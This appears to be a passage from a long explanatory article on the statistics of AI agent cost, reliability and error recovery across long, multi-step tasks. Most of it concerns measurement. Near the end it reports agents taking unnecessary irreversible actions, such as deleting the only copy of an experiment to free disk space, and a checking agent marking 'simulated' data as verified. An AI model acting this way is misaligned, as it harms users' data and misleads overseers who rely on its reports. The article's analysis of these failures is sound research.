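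All these distributions mix easy and hard tasks. Measuring how much cost varies on the same task requires repeated runs. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt each of 500 real software problems four times. On average, a model's most expensive run on a problem cost about twice as much as its cheapest, though in extreme cases the difference was a factor of 30. If costs were lognormal, a twofold range over four runs would correspond to a σ of about a third, so the mean would be only about 6% above the median. Most of the variation is therefore between problems. But four runs have only a 4% chance of including a one-in-a-hundred run, so the typical range doesn't rule out a heavy tail for each problem.

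When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. The eight models also tended to use more tokens on problems they all failed than on problems they all solved; for Kimi-K2, the difference was about two million tokens. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and likewise reports that failed attempts cost more than successful ones. An evaluator who averages the cost of only the successful runs will therefore underestimate the average cost of all runs.

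The agents could not predict their own token use well either. When Bai and colleagues asked them for an estimate before each task, the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. Instructions also affect token use. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem raised it by 29.7%.

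### Runs that reach a limit

Most evaluations stop a run when it reaches a limit on time, tokens or steps. Statisticians call this censoring. The evaluator knows that the run would have taken longer than the limit, but not how much longer.

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) gives an extreme example. Three models debated the answer to a question, and a fourth model call scored their agreement after each round. The debate ended when the scores gave a clear enough signal, or after eight rounds. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, 99.5% of the debates reached the eight-round limit, so the 95th and 99th percentiles of debate length were both eight and only reflect the limit. With a limit of twenty rounds, both might have been twenty, because the agreement scores were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones and seldom gave a signal clear enough to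 end a debate.

A limit can also enter the data by accident. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (Creadore and Woakz, 2026) examines 8,843 tool calls recorded by an agent system called Praxa. The 99th percentile of the recorded durations was 2,147,483,647 milliseconds, or almost 25 days. That is the largest number the database field could hold, and it appeared in 121 records of calls that the user's device had abandoned. Among calls that the server recorded as finished, the 99th percentile was 38 seconds. The first figure counts each abandoned call as almost 25 days long and the second leaves those calls out, so neither describes all the calls.

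Another 448 calls (5.1%) had no recorded duration. Creadore and Woakz show how to find bounds without guessing the missing values, by assuming first that they all fall below a given threshold and then that they all fall above it. Because more than 5% of the values are missing, these data give no upper bound even for the 95th percentile.

When runs have different time limits, Kaplan-Meier estimation uses the information in the unfinished runs. Suppose the company runs ten similar migrations, three chosen at random to have a four-hour limit and the other seven with a ten-hour limit. Five runs finish, after 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 hours, and the other five reach their limits.

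The method works through the finishing times in order. At each one, it multiplies the estimated share of runs still going by the fraction of the remaining runs that don't finish at that moment:

- At 1 hour, one of ten runs finishes, which leaves 90%.
- At 2 hours, one of nine finishes, which leaves 90% × 8/9, or 80%.
- At 3 hours, one of eight finishes, which leaves 80% × 7/8, or 70%.
- At 4 hours, three runs reach their limit. The estimate stays at 70%, but only four runs remain under observation.
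- At 6 hours, one of those four finishes, which leaves 70% × 3/4, or 52.5%.
- At 8 hours, one of three finishes, which leaves 52.5% × 2/3, or 35%.

The estimated median is 8 hours, where the estimate first falls below 50%. Ignoring the unfinished runs would give a median of 3 hours, and treating the limits as finishing times would give 4 hours. The company can also use the area under the curve to estimate the average time a run uses under a ten-hour limit, which is about six and a half hours. But it can't estimate the 90th percentile, or the mean if there were no limit, because 35% of runs are still going when observation stops. Any figure for those runs depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail.

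If every run has the same limit, the method only reproduces the observed share of unfinished runs at each moment. It also assumes that the runs cut off at a given time would have continued like those that remain. This is reasonable when the limits are random, but may not be when users interrupt the runs. In a sample of interruptions that Anthropic had Claude classify, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Treating these as ordinary censoring would probably make long turns look rarer than they are. Crashed runs need separate treatment because they will never finish.

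### Cut-offs and restarts

A cut-off limits how long a step can take, but it turns some slow successes into failures. In the uniform retry example, allowing at most ten attempts per step reduces the mean from infinity to 2.9 attempts but leaves 9% of steps unsolved. Allowing 100 attempts raises the mean to 5.2 and leaves 1% unsolved. Even with the 100-attempt limit, a task with 100 such steps would succeed only 37% of the time.

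Restarting a slow step, rather than abandoning it, can avoid this loss. If an agent restarts a step whenever it has run for time t, the expected total time is the average length of an attempt, including those cut off at t, divided by the chance that an attempt finishes within t. In the lognormal example with σ = 2, an attempt with a one-minute cut-off takes 0.67 minutes on average and has a 50% chance of finishing. The expected total is therefore 1.34 minutes, compared with 7.4 without restarts. For 100 steps, the expected total is a little over two hours instead of twelve.

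Restarting a slow step helps only if each new attempt has a fresh chance of being fast. A request stuck on an overloaded server may finish sooner if it is sent again, but an agent that restarted the five-hour copying step every hour would never finish it. The classic work on restarts dealt with the first kind of delay. In the 1990s, Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and colleagues studied programs that solve logic and arrangement puzzles by making random choices and backing out of dead ends. The same program could take very different times on the same puzzle, because a bad early choice could trap it in a huge, fruitless search. Restarting with new random choices removed the heavy tail.

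Bai and colleagues' results suggest that some delays come from the problem and others from the particular run. Costs usually differ less between runs of the same problem than between problems, and restarts can't remove the differences between problems. Restarts could help in the rare cases where one run costs many times as much as another run of the same problem, especially if the agent keeps returning to the same files.

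Meir and colleagues proposed a different remedy, Reset-and-Discard, for many separate problems that share a fixed budget. It gives every problem one attempt, discards those the model solves, and repeats with the rest. The usual approach, working on one problem until it is solved, can use up the whole budget on a nearly impossible one. When Reset-and-Discard is applied to 100 problems whose success rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the first 100 attempts solve 50 on average, and the next 50 solve about 17. After nine rounds and about 283 attempts, 90 are solved.

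When the exponent is below 1, the number of problems solved by the usual approach grows more slowly than the budget. With Reset-and-Discard, which moves on to another problem after every attempt, it grows in proportion to the budget as long as plenty of untried problems remain. Meir and colleagues proved that this is the best policy among those that make independent attempts without knowing each problem's difficulty in advance. They also replayed a coding agent's recorded attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, and found that Reset-and-Discard solved as many problems as the usual approach with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

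The saving comes from postponing hard problems, so it disappears if they all have to be solved eventually. The total number of attempts is then the same in any order. So Reset-and-Discard can help a company choose which of many software bugs to fix with a limited budget, but it can't shorten a migration in which all 100 steps are necessary.

Both methods also need a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Meir and colleagues proved that, even with an imperfect check, their method keeps its advantage over other ways of using the same attempts, provided that the rates at which the check rejects correct answers and accepts incorrect ones add up to less than 1. But if the check accepts a wrong answer, the method still treats the problem as solved and never returns to it.

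Finally, the agent must be able to repeat the step safely. It can merge duplicate customers repeatedly on a copy of the database, then keep the first version that passes the check. If it emails every customer about the new website and receives no confirmation, the messages may already have gone out, and a retry could send them twice. A restart in the middle of copying may leave some records in the new database, so the next attempt has to remove or recognise them. Saving progress at intervals reduces the work lost in a restart, but it doesn't undo actions such as sending an email.

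## Does success on long chains match the product of the step success rates?

One can test the product of separately measured step success rates by comparing it with how often the agent completes the whole task in one run. In published comparisons, agents complete some long chains almost twice as often as the product predicts and others slightly less often. Much of this disagreement comes from how each benchmark builds and grades its long tasks.

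### Twenty subtasks in one run

The most extensive of these tests is *APIFlow-Bench*, from the software company Postman. It has 13 "worlds", each a simulated online service with its own data, and every task is a support ticket. In one ticket, a nightly download fails because an access token has expired, so the agent has to renew the token, fetch the latest reading and report it with its reference number. Of the 467 tasks, 241 are single subtasks and 226 are chains of up to 20 subtasks in the same world. Nineteen models attempted each task five times. To pass, an agent must leave the service in the right state and give the right final answer.

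Agents passed 92.9% of runs on single subtasks and 74.4% on 20-subtask chains in nine of the worlds. Assuming independent steps, Postman's researchers multiplied the subtask success rates for each model and world, and the resulting predictions for 20-subtask chains averaged 41.4%. For two-subtask chains, the average prediction matched the actual success rate of 84%, although large errors in individual worlds cancelled out. The gap between predicted and actual success widened as the chains grew.

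An agent can pass a chain without completing all 20 subtasks, although the product assumes it must complete every one. The agent receives one compressed instruction for the last subtask. The grader checks the final answer, the final state and only those earlier results that later ones depend on. The median successful run made 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask, so agents probably skipped some of the work. If only four subtasks mattered, each with a 92.9% success rate, agents would pass 74% of the chains even if all failures were independent.

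As a second explanation, *APIFlow-Bench* suggests that a model that does well on the early parts of a world tends to do well on the later ones. This correlation would also raise chain success above the product. Measuring how much of the 33-point gap it explains would require multiplying the success rates of only those subtasks that the chain grader enforces.

The sample also includes only nine worlds, and success rates vary widely among them. Agents passed 4% of the 20-subtask runs in one world and 18% in another, and these two worlds account for 77% of all failures. In the other seven, agents passed 92.5% of the runs, almost exactly their success rate on single subtasks. A tenth world as hard as the worst two would have lowered the overall success rate from 74% to 68%.

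In nearly all the failures in those two hard worlds, the agent put the service into the right state but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. This happened in 169 runs across the nine worlds, and 167 of them were in those two. The drop from 93% to 74% therefore comes mostly from two chains whose final answer almost every model got wrong, rather than from a small loss at each added subtask. Those answers may be hard in themselves, or hard only after a long run. Testing the last subtask of each chain alone would help to show which.

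The researchers left out two other full-length worlds because no model passed their 20-subtask chains in any of 95 runs each. The graders there check steps that the compressed instruction doesn't mention, though a reference solution does pass. The agents may have failed because the instruction was incomplete or because the chains were too hard. Leaving out tasks that every agent failed makes agents look better, but the gap between actual and predicted success remains when both worlds are included. Success falls to 60.9%, while the average prediction for all eleven worlds would be at most 52%, even if the product for the two extra worlds were 100%.

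Another filter matters more for heavy tails. Postman kept a subtask only if a fairly weak model solved it in at least three of ten attempts. A subtask that this model solves 10% of the time has only a 7% chance of passing. When repairs failed, the researchers ended the chain early, so two worlds stop after 5 and 14 subtasks. The benchmark therefore contains few subtasks that are very hard on their own, and its results may not apply to work that contains them.

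Even so, the five repeated runs show that difficulty varies widely between tasks. Across the 19 models, the share of tasks that a model passed at least once (pass@5) ranged from 85% to 92%, while the share it passed all five times (pass^5) ranged from 42% to 86%. Chance alone would have produced a spread of about 7 points in pass^5. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-mini, passed 68.5% of runs. If every task were equally hard for it, it would have passed all five runs on only 15% of tasks, not 42%.

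### Longer tasks made of different work

Khanal and colleagues concluded the opposite, that success falls faster with length than it would if errors were independent. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. In the standard harness, average success was 76% on tasks that would take a person up to 5 minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52% on tasks of over 2 hours.

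The paper's main example is Qwen3 30B, which passed 75.8% of runs on short tasks. The paper treats a long task as four short ones, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%. The model actually passed 22% of runs on long tasks.

They don't derive the exponent of 4. Their short sample software tasks typically take 4 to 6 steps and their long ones 15 to 25, so the ratio of long to short could be anything from 2.5 to about 6. The prediction for Qwen3 30B would then range from 50% down to 19%. If the exponent is above 5.4, the model did better than predicted. The short-task score is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 84%. An exponent of 4 turns that interval into predictions from 20% to 51%, so the observed 22% could still fit.

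Qwen3 30B is also unusual. With the same exponent, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than predicted. The average prediction was 46%, and the actual average was 50.5%. Success on very long tasks should have been lower still, but it was slightly higher.

A more basic problem is that the short and long tasks involve different work. A short software task might be to fix one faulty line, and a long one to add a login system to a web application. Nobody measured how often the models could complete each piece of the long task separately. In document processing, long tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while the sample short task needs 3 to 5. An exponent of 4 is therefore far too high for document processing. The harness also stopped runs that used more than 120,000 input tokens, which long tasks were more likely to do.

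Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster decline to positive correlation between errors. But if step success rates had stayed the same, positive correlation would have slowed the decline. As evidence, they report that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. Few errors can have accumulated by then, so the more likely explanation is that the first subtask of a very long task is harder.

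They also propose four metrics, including a reliability decay curve and a graceful degradation score. The curve shows pass^k for each of the four task lengths. The score gives partial credit for completed subtasks, weighted by importance. From short to very long tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, so an average over both would hide how much the decline depends on the kind of work.

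The variance amplification factor, which divides the variance of success on the two longer groups of tasks by the variance on the two shorter ones, is less informative because the average success rates almost determine it. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. For GLM-4.5 Air, which passed 90.7% of runs on shorter tasks and 72.7% on longer ones, this formula gives a factor of 2.35, and the reported factor is 2.37. For Qwen3 32B, both figures are 1.26. Khanal and colleagues call a high factor a sign of capability, and the four strongest models had factors of about 2.4 to 2.6, while the rest had 1.26 or less. But a strong model gets a high factor because its success rate falls from near 100%, where variance is low, towards 50%, where it is greatest.

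The fourth metric, the meltdown onset point, is meant to detect when an agent starts behaving incoherently. It measures the entropy, or variety, of the agent's tool choices over five calls. The entropy exceeds the chosen threshold of 1.711 bits only if those calls include at least four different tools. An agent that repeats the same call has an entropy of zero, so the metric does not detect such loops, although Khanal and colleagues include them in their description of a meltdown. This way of measuring meltdowns may partly explain their surprising finding that two of the best models melted down most often, in 19% and 13% of runs on very long tasks.

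### Accuracy that falls during a run

Another test of the product is whether step accuracy stays constant within a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) ran nine models on synthetic tasks of up to 32 steps, such as tracking account balances or following a hidden chain of links with a lookup tool. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric curve, in which each extra step multiplies success by the same factor, fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop. But in long runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

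Errors that carry forward could also explain these figures, which Mittal takes as a sign that agents become more likely to fail as they go on. If an agent records a wrong balance at step 5, the balance may still be wrong at step 20, even if the agent has handled every later transaction correctly. If an agent had a constant 9% chance per step of making its first error, and every later answer were then wrong, average accuracy over 32 steps would fall from 59% in the first third to 8% in the last.

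The lookup results are also too noisy to establish the shape of the decline. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with 2 or 4 links, 87% of the time with 8 and 13% of the time with 16. A constant step success rate that gave 87% at 8 links would give 76% at 16. But Qwen2.5-7B did better with 16 links (33%) than with 4 (7%). Every published success rate is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so each probably represents only about 15 runs. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are also old.

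A single average of step reliability can be misleading. Mittal projects success rates of 42% on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks from a mean step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61^8 is only 2% and 0.61^100 is practically zero. These projections would make sense if they were averages of separate predictions for each combination of model and task, and roughly a quarter of the combinations had nearly perfect step reliability. Those combinations would account for almost all the successes on 100-step tasks.

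Sinha and colleagues designed their experiment so that one error wouldn't affect the scoring of later turns. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model changes its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. The turns are all about equally difficult, so a fall in accuracy can't come from later turns being harder.

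Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell over successive turns when it answered without written reasoning. It was almost perfect on the first turn but had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have given it an 86% chance.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share of errors among them, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Some models did worse than on the first turn even when all the earlier answers were correct, which suggests that a long history alone can reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models handled a long, correct history better, and those with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

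Because the experimenters chose the errors, this is direct evidence that one mistake can cause another. Unlike a long, correct history, self-conditioning doesn't make error-free runs less likely, because those runs contain no mistakes to imitate. It lowers average accuracy across turns and makes a run harder to rescue after a mistake.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because the harness removed their earlier reasoning and they worked out each turn afresh. Keeping only the most recent turns helped models that didn't reason, whereas Mittal found that a shortened history made success fall faster with length. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model needs only the latest total and the word list for the adding task, while other tasks may depend on something the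 shortened history leaves out.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks that are more realistic, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. However, an agent may repeat a mistake because it is facing the same obstacle again, rather than because it is imitating itself.

### The same bugs with and without earlier mistakes

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 100 chains that the researchers assembled from real software bugs. Nearly all the chains are three bugs long, and later fixes touch the same code as earlier ones. The models attempted the chains under two main conditions. In the reset condition, the researchers installed the developers' own fixes for all earlier bugs before the agent started on the next. In the continuous condition, the agent kept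 working on the code as it had left it.

The table gives averages over the seven models and three ways of managing the conversation history. The rates for individual bugs cover the 97 chains with exactly three bugs, and the last column covers all 100 chains.

| Condition | First bug fixed | Second bug fixed | Third bug fixed | Product of the three | Whole chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to correct code before each bug | 55% | 63% | 65% | 23% | 20% |
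| Agent keeps its own earlier edits | 56% | 35% | 22% | 4% | 17% |

In the reset condition, each bug has a separate run, so the 20% in the last column is a prediction that assumes the steps are independent, calculated chain by chain. The actual figure for continuous work is 17%, so the prediction was only slightly too high for these short chains.

The agents' earlier mistakes lowered the success rate per bug from 58.9% to 36.5%. They barely changed whole-chain success, because most of the extra failures happened in chains that had already failed.

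Multiplying the three success rates from the continuous runs alone predicts that 4% of runs would fix all three bugs, about a quarter of the true figure. The prediction is too low because successes tended to occur in the same runs. Roughly four in five of the continuous runs that fixed the third bug had also fixed the first two, compared with about one in three in the reset condition. Both conditions used the same bugs and models, so differences in difficulty can't explain the change.

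The reset product of 23% is a little above the actual 20%, perhaps because of how Jin and colleagues chose the chains. They kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half of the bugs when it started from correct code. A chain of three could therefore include one bug that Qwen3.7-Max had failed to fix, but not two. This filter spreads the hard bugs more evenly between chains, which lowers whole-chain success. Like Postman's benchmark, theirs therefore also leaves out the hardest combinations.

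The agents' mistakes don't account for all of the dependence. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some tests for later bugs may check details of the developers' earlier fixes that no bug report mentions. They also attribute 318 of 663 later failures to earlier edits because the same agent fixed the same bug when it started from correct code. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, since an agent that fixes a bug half the time in both conditions would fail after earlier edits but succeed from correct code in a quarter of comparisons.

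A third condition in the study bears on self-conditioning. The agent kept its conversation from earlier bugs as well as its edits, so it could see its previous errors and dead ends. Success per bug was 36.9%, almost the same as the 36.5% with a fresh conversation, and GPT-5.5 did better with the old conversation. This fits the finding that reasoning protects models from self-conditioning, though useful information in the conversation may have offset some harm. For these agents, the damage seems to come mainly from the faulty code they wrote rather than from seeing the earlier conversation.

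*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) found a larger effect in longer projects. It divided the development of seven software projects into 98 milestones and gave partial credit on each for adding the required features without breaking existing ones. Agents scored above 80% when they started each milestone from the developers' code, but at most 38% when they built on their own earlier code. On one project, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93% to 21%.

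These scores are averages over milestones, so they don't fall merely because a longer project offers more chances to fail. If milestones were independent, the average would be the same in both conditions. The drop therefore shows that earlier work affected later work. Deng and colleagues didn't calculate the product of the separate success rates, so we can't tell whether it would predict completion of a whole project.

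### Hard steps or dependent steps?

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, distinguish three reasons why agents may fail more on longer tasks. There are more chances to make an error, the individual stages may be harder, and earlier events may make later stages harder. They recommend testing the same agent on each stage from a correct starting point, multiplying the success rates within each task, and comparing the product with the success rate on complete runs. Their summary measure, the horizon residual, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of predicted to observed success, and is positive when agents do worse than predicted.

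For the 20-subtask chains in *APIFlow-Bench*, the residual is ln(0.414/0.744), or −0.59. For Jin and colleagues' results, with the reset result as the prediction, it is ln(0.20/0.17), or +0.16. Postman's grader lets agents skip subtasks and Jin and colleagues' tests don't, so the opposite signs don't mean that earlier work helps agents when they use online services and hurts them when they fix bugs. Peng and colleagues stress that the residual measures a mismatch but doesn't explain it. None of the nine earlier studies they reviewed follows their full procedure.

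The product is also noisy when each rate comes from only a few runs. Peng and colleagues approximate the squared standard error of the product's logarithm as the sum over stages of (1 − q)/(mq), where q is a stage's success rate and m is the number of runs used to measure it. With 20 stages, a 95% success rate and five runs per stage, the standard error is 0.46, so the prediction for one model in one world could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 1.6. Postman's figures are therefore usable only as averages over many models and worlds.

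The clearest evidence that a step's success depends on earlier steps comes from the experiments that changed the earlier steps' output while keeping the next step the same. Sinha and colleagues used artificial answers, and Jin and colleagues and Deng and colleagues used correct code. The clearest evidence of unequal difficulty comes from repeated runs. GPT-5.4-mini passed 42% of Postman's tasks in all five runs, which could not have happened if all the tasks were equally hard for it. Those results are for whole tasks, so they don't show how difficulty varies between the steps within a task.

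The other results fit either explanation. Postman's 33-point gap could come from correlated successes or from subtasks that didn't have to succeed. Khanal and colleagues observed a decline as tasks got longer, but the kind of work also changed, and both could have contributed. The fall in step accuracy that Mittal reported could come from errors that stay in the record.

Even when errors are much more common after other errors, the earlier errors may not be the cause. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software agents get the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Similar rates could arise without any error causing another. Suppose 5% of steps lie in long, hard stretches where the agent errs 60% of the time, and it errs on 2% of the rest. It would then get the next step wrong about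 3% of the time after a correct step and 38% of the time after a wrong one. Wang and colleagues also caution that task difficulty may partly explain why errors cluster. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by correcting a wrong step, letting the agent continue, and checking whether it still fails on the next one.

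## Which steps ruin a run, and how often do agents recover?

An agent can get a step wrong and still complete the task. If it mistypes a table name during the database migration, it gets an error message and corrects the name at the next step. If it copies billing addresses into the delivery address field, it gets no error message, and later steps build on the mistake. Each mistake counts as one failed step out of 100. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Failure as a Process* that 71% of successful coding-agent runs had recovered from at least one error. How much a step matters therefore depends on how likely the agent is to get it wrong and how likely it is to correct the error in time.

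### A model with recovery

In Wang and colleagues' model of recovery, a run is on track, in error but recoverable, or lost. At each step, an on-track run falls into error with probability q. A run in error gets back on track with probability r, becomes lost with probability b, and otherwise stays in error. A lost run stays lost. The task succeeds if the run is on track at the end.

The table shows the chance of success on a 100-step task when b is 5%.

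| Chance of an error per step (q) | Chance of recovery per step (r) | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 5% |
| 3% | 5% | 23% |
| 1.5% | 5% | 46% |
| 3% | 15% | 45% |
| 3% | 25% | 58% |
| 1.5% | 25% | 75% |

Without recovery, the success rate is 0.97^100, or about 5%, as in the usual calculation. Starting from a 5% recovery rate, halving the error rate raises success from 23% to 46%. Raising the recovery rate to 25% instead raises it to 58%.

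This is because an error eventually ruins the run with probability b/(b + r). That probability is one half when r is 5% and one sixth when r is 25%, so the increase cuts the losses from each error to a third. Doubling r to 10% gives only 36% success, and r has to reach about 15% to help as much as halving the errors.

The model treats all errors alike, but some are much easier for agents to correct. Suppose each step of a 100-step task has a 95% success rate before any corrections. The agent corrects 99% of its errors at 95 of the steps, but only 20% at the other five. An ordinary step then ruins 0.05% of the runs that reach it, while each of the five ruins 4%. The agent completes 78% of runs, and the five steps cause about four-fifths of the failures. A list of step success rates wouldn't reveal these five steps, because all 100 rates are the same. The independent-step prediction of 0.6%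 would also be far too low.

### How often agents recover

Measured recovery rates range from under 20% to over 80%, partly because researchers define recovery differently. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents used websites, documents and spreadsheets. The agents corrected 725 of their 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help. An error counted as corrected once the agent fixed the immediate problem, even if it later failed the task. For 172 of the corrected errors, nothing in the record showed the agent had noticed the error.

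Three models corrected between 46% and 66% of their errors on computer tasks, and GPT-5 corrected 33% on web tasks. The web recordings had no screenshots, which may have made recoveries harder to confirm. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B corrected only 19% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in 14% of the runs that contained any.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* uses a stricter measure, counting an agent as recovered only if it then solves the whole task. The study covers 2,518 runs: 1,851 on tasks in a computer terminal, 565 on software bugs and 102 on biological data analysis. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators judged each step by what the agent knew at the time. Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs where the annotators marked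 a mistake.

That average combines very different results across kinds of work. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of software tasks but only 19% of terminal tasks. The researchers attribute this gap to feedback, since agents can use software tests to detect a mistake and confirm the fix. The terminal tasks may also have been harder.

Noticing a mistake made little difference to whether agents recovered, perhaps because they didn't always know how to fix it. On software tasks, agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they had noticed the mistake. On terminal tasks, they recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they didn't.

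A recovery rate measured on short tasks may be too high for long ones. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), agents repaired 84% of failed goals within three further checks when the workload was small, but only 70% when it was about sixteen times larger. Allowing seven checks raised these figures to 88% and 73%, so the gap barely changed. To reflect this, the three-state model would need a recovery rate that falls as tasks grow.

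The time available for recovery also varies. Zhao and colleagues marked the decisive error in each of 1,184 failed runs, and the point after which they saw no correct attempt at recovery. The median gap between the two was one step, but in 239 runs it was more than ten. These points describe what the agents did, so a different agent might have recovered later.

### Where failed runs go wrong

In one of those runs, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. By step 6 it was building the site in the wrong folder, and it didn't find out until step 23, when it tried to save the finished work to the repository. Across all the failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. The median run lasted 27 steps. An AI model drafted the annotations,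 and two people reviewed every failed run.

Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake that led to failure in 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering questions. The median position of this mistake was 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), evidence of the mistake appeared before the failure, but the agents didn't act on it in 88% of those runs. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to check the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

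An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the error after being restored.

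Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, and the study doesn't compare its annotations with those of people given the same instructions. But for 88 of the runs, human annotators had already marked a decisive mistake for an earlier dataset. The step Claude marked as the origin was within one step of that mistake in 59% of these runs.

Wang and colleagues also studied only failed runs, so their finding that agents ignored 88% of the evidence against their mistakes may not hold for all runs. Their sample excludes runs in which an agent noticed such evidence, corrected the mistake and completed the task. Zhao and colleagues included successful runs. Among runs with a visible error signal, agents responded before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones, or about 56% overall.

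An early origin doesn't show that early steps are harder. Suppose every step of a 100-step task has the same 3% chance of an error. In half of the runs that contain an error, the first one comes by step 22. A median origin 18% of the way through a run is therefore close to what equally hard steps could produce.

In *Locating Hidden Failures*, AI judges classified 6,967 mistakes that people had marked. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Errors in reasoning and planning made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. Many of the faulty actions resulted from an earlier error, so counting all mistakes by type can draw attention away from the errors that led to others.

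In 43% of the failed runs in that study, the annotators found no single mistake that turned the run towards failure. The researchers describe these failures as building up gradually.

The paper that introduces Scout, a small model trained to find mistakes, argues that agents would be more reliable if someone caught and corrected their first mistake. It didn't test this during a run, and instead used Scout to choose among several finished runs of the same task. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, with smaller gains on SWE-bench Verified (2.4 points, to 78.0%) and BixBench (3.1 points, to 53.2%). Choosing among finished runs can help only if at least one of them succeeded. Finding the first mistake is also difficult. The best of six large models identified the exact step in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed terminal runs.

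Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, compared agents' failures on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. For their benchmark, HORIZON, they lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks, and collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. An AI judge sorted the failures into seven categories. On 40 failed runs, its labels agreed closely with one person's (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Two experts who labelled 40 failures agreed less closely with each other (a kappa of 0.61).

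Four of HORIZON's categories describe errors that arise as the agent works, and together they account for 72.5% of failures. They are problems with the environment, misunderstood instructions, poor planning and the accumulation of earlier errors. The other 27.5% of failures come from limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer, but memory failures account for at most 27.5% over all task lengths. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, errors of memory and context made up only 1.2% of mistakes. The two studies' findings on the importance of planning are more similar. HORIZON's categories apply to whole runs, so they can't identify the step at which a plan went wrong.

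### Failures that do lasting damage

Two agents can have the same success rate and very different expected losses. Suppose both complete 95% of database migrations. When the first agent fails, it stops and leaves the old database intact, and an employee spends $100 worth of time finishing the job. Its expected loss is $5 a run. The second agent usually fails in the same way, but in 0.1% of runs it deletes the only copy of the customer records, which costs the company $500,000. Its expected loss is 4.9% of $100 plus 0.1% of $500,000, or about $505 a run.

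That is a hundred times as much, and nearly all of it comes from one failure in fifty. A trial of 100 runs would probably not reveal the difference, because the second agent has a 90% chance of not deleting the records in any of them.

Successful runs can do damage too. In a safety audit reported in *Locating Hidden Failures*, an AI judge identified 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. This judge and a second AI judge differed on how many solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, with one counting 3 and the other 14. Step success rates can't measure damage, because the annotators had marked 54% of the first judge's 65 unsafe actions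 as correct steps.

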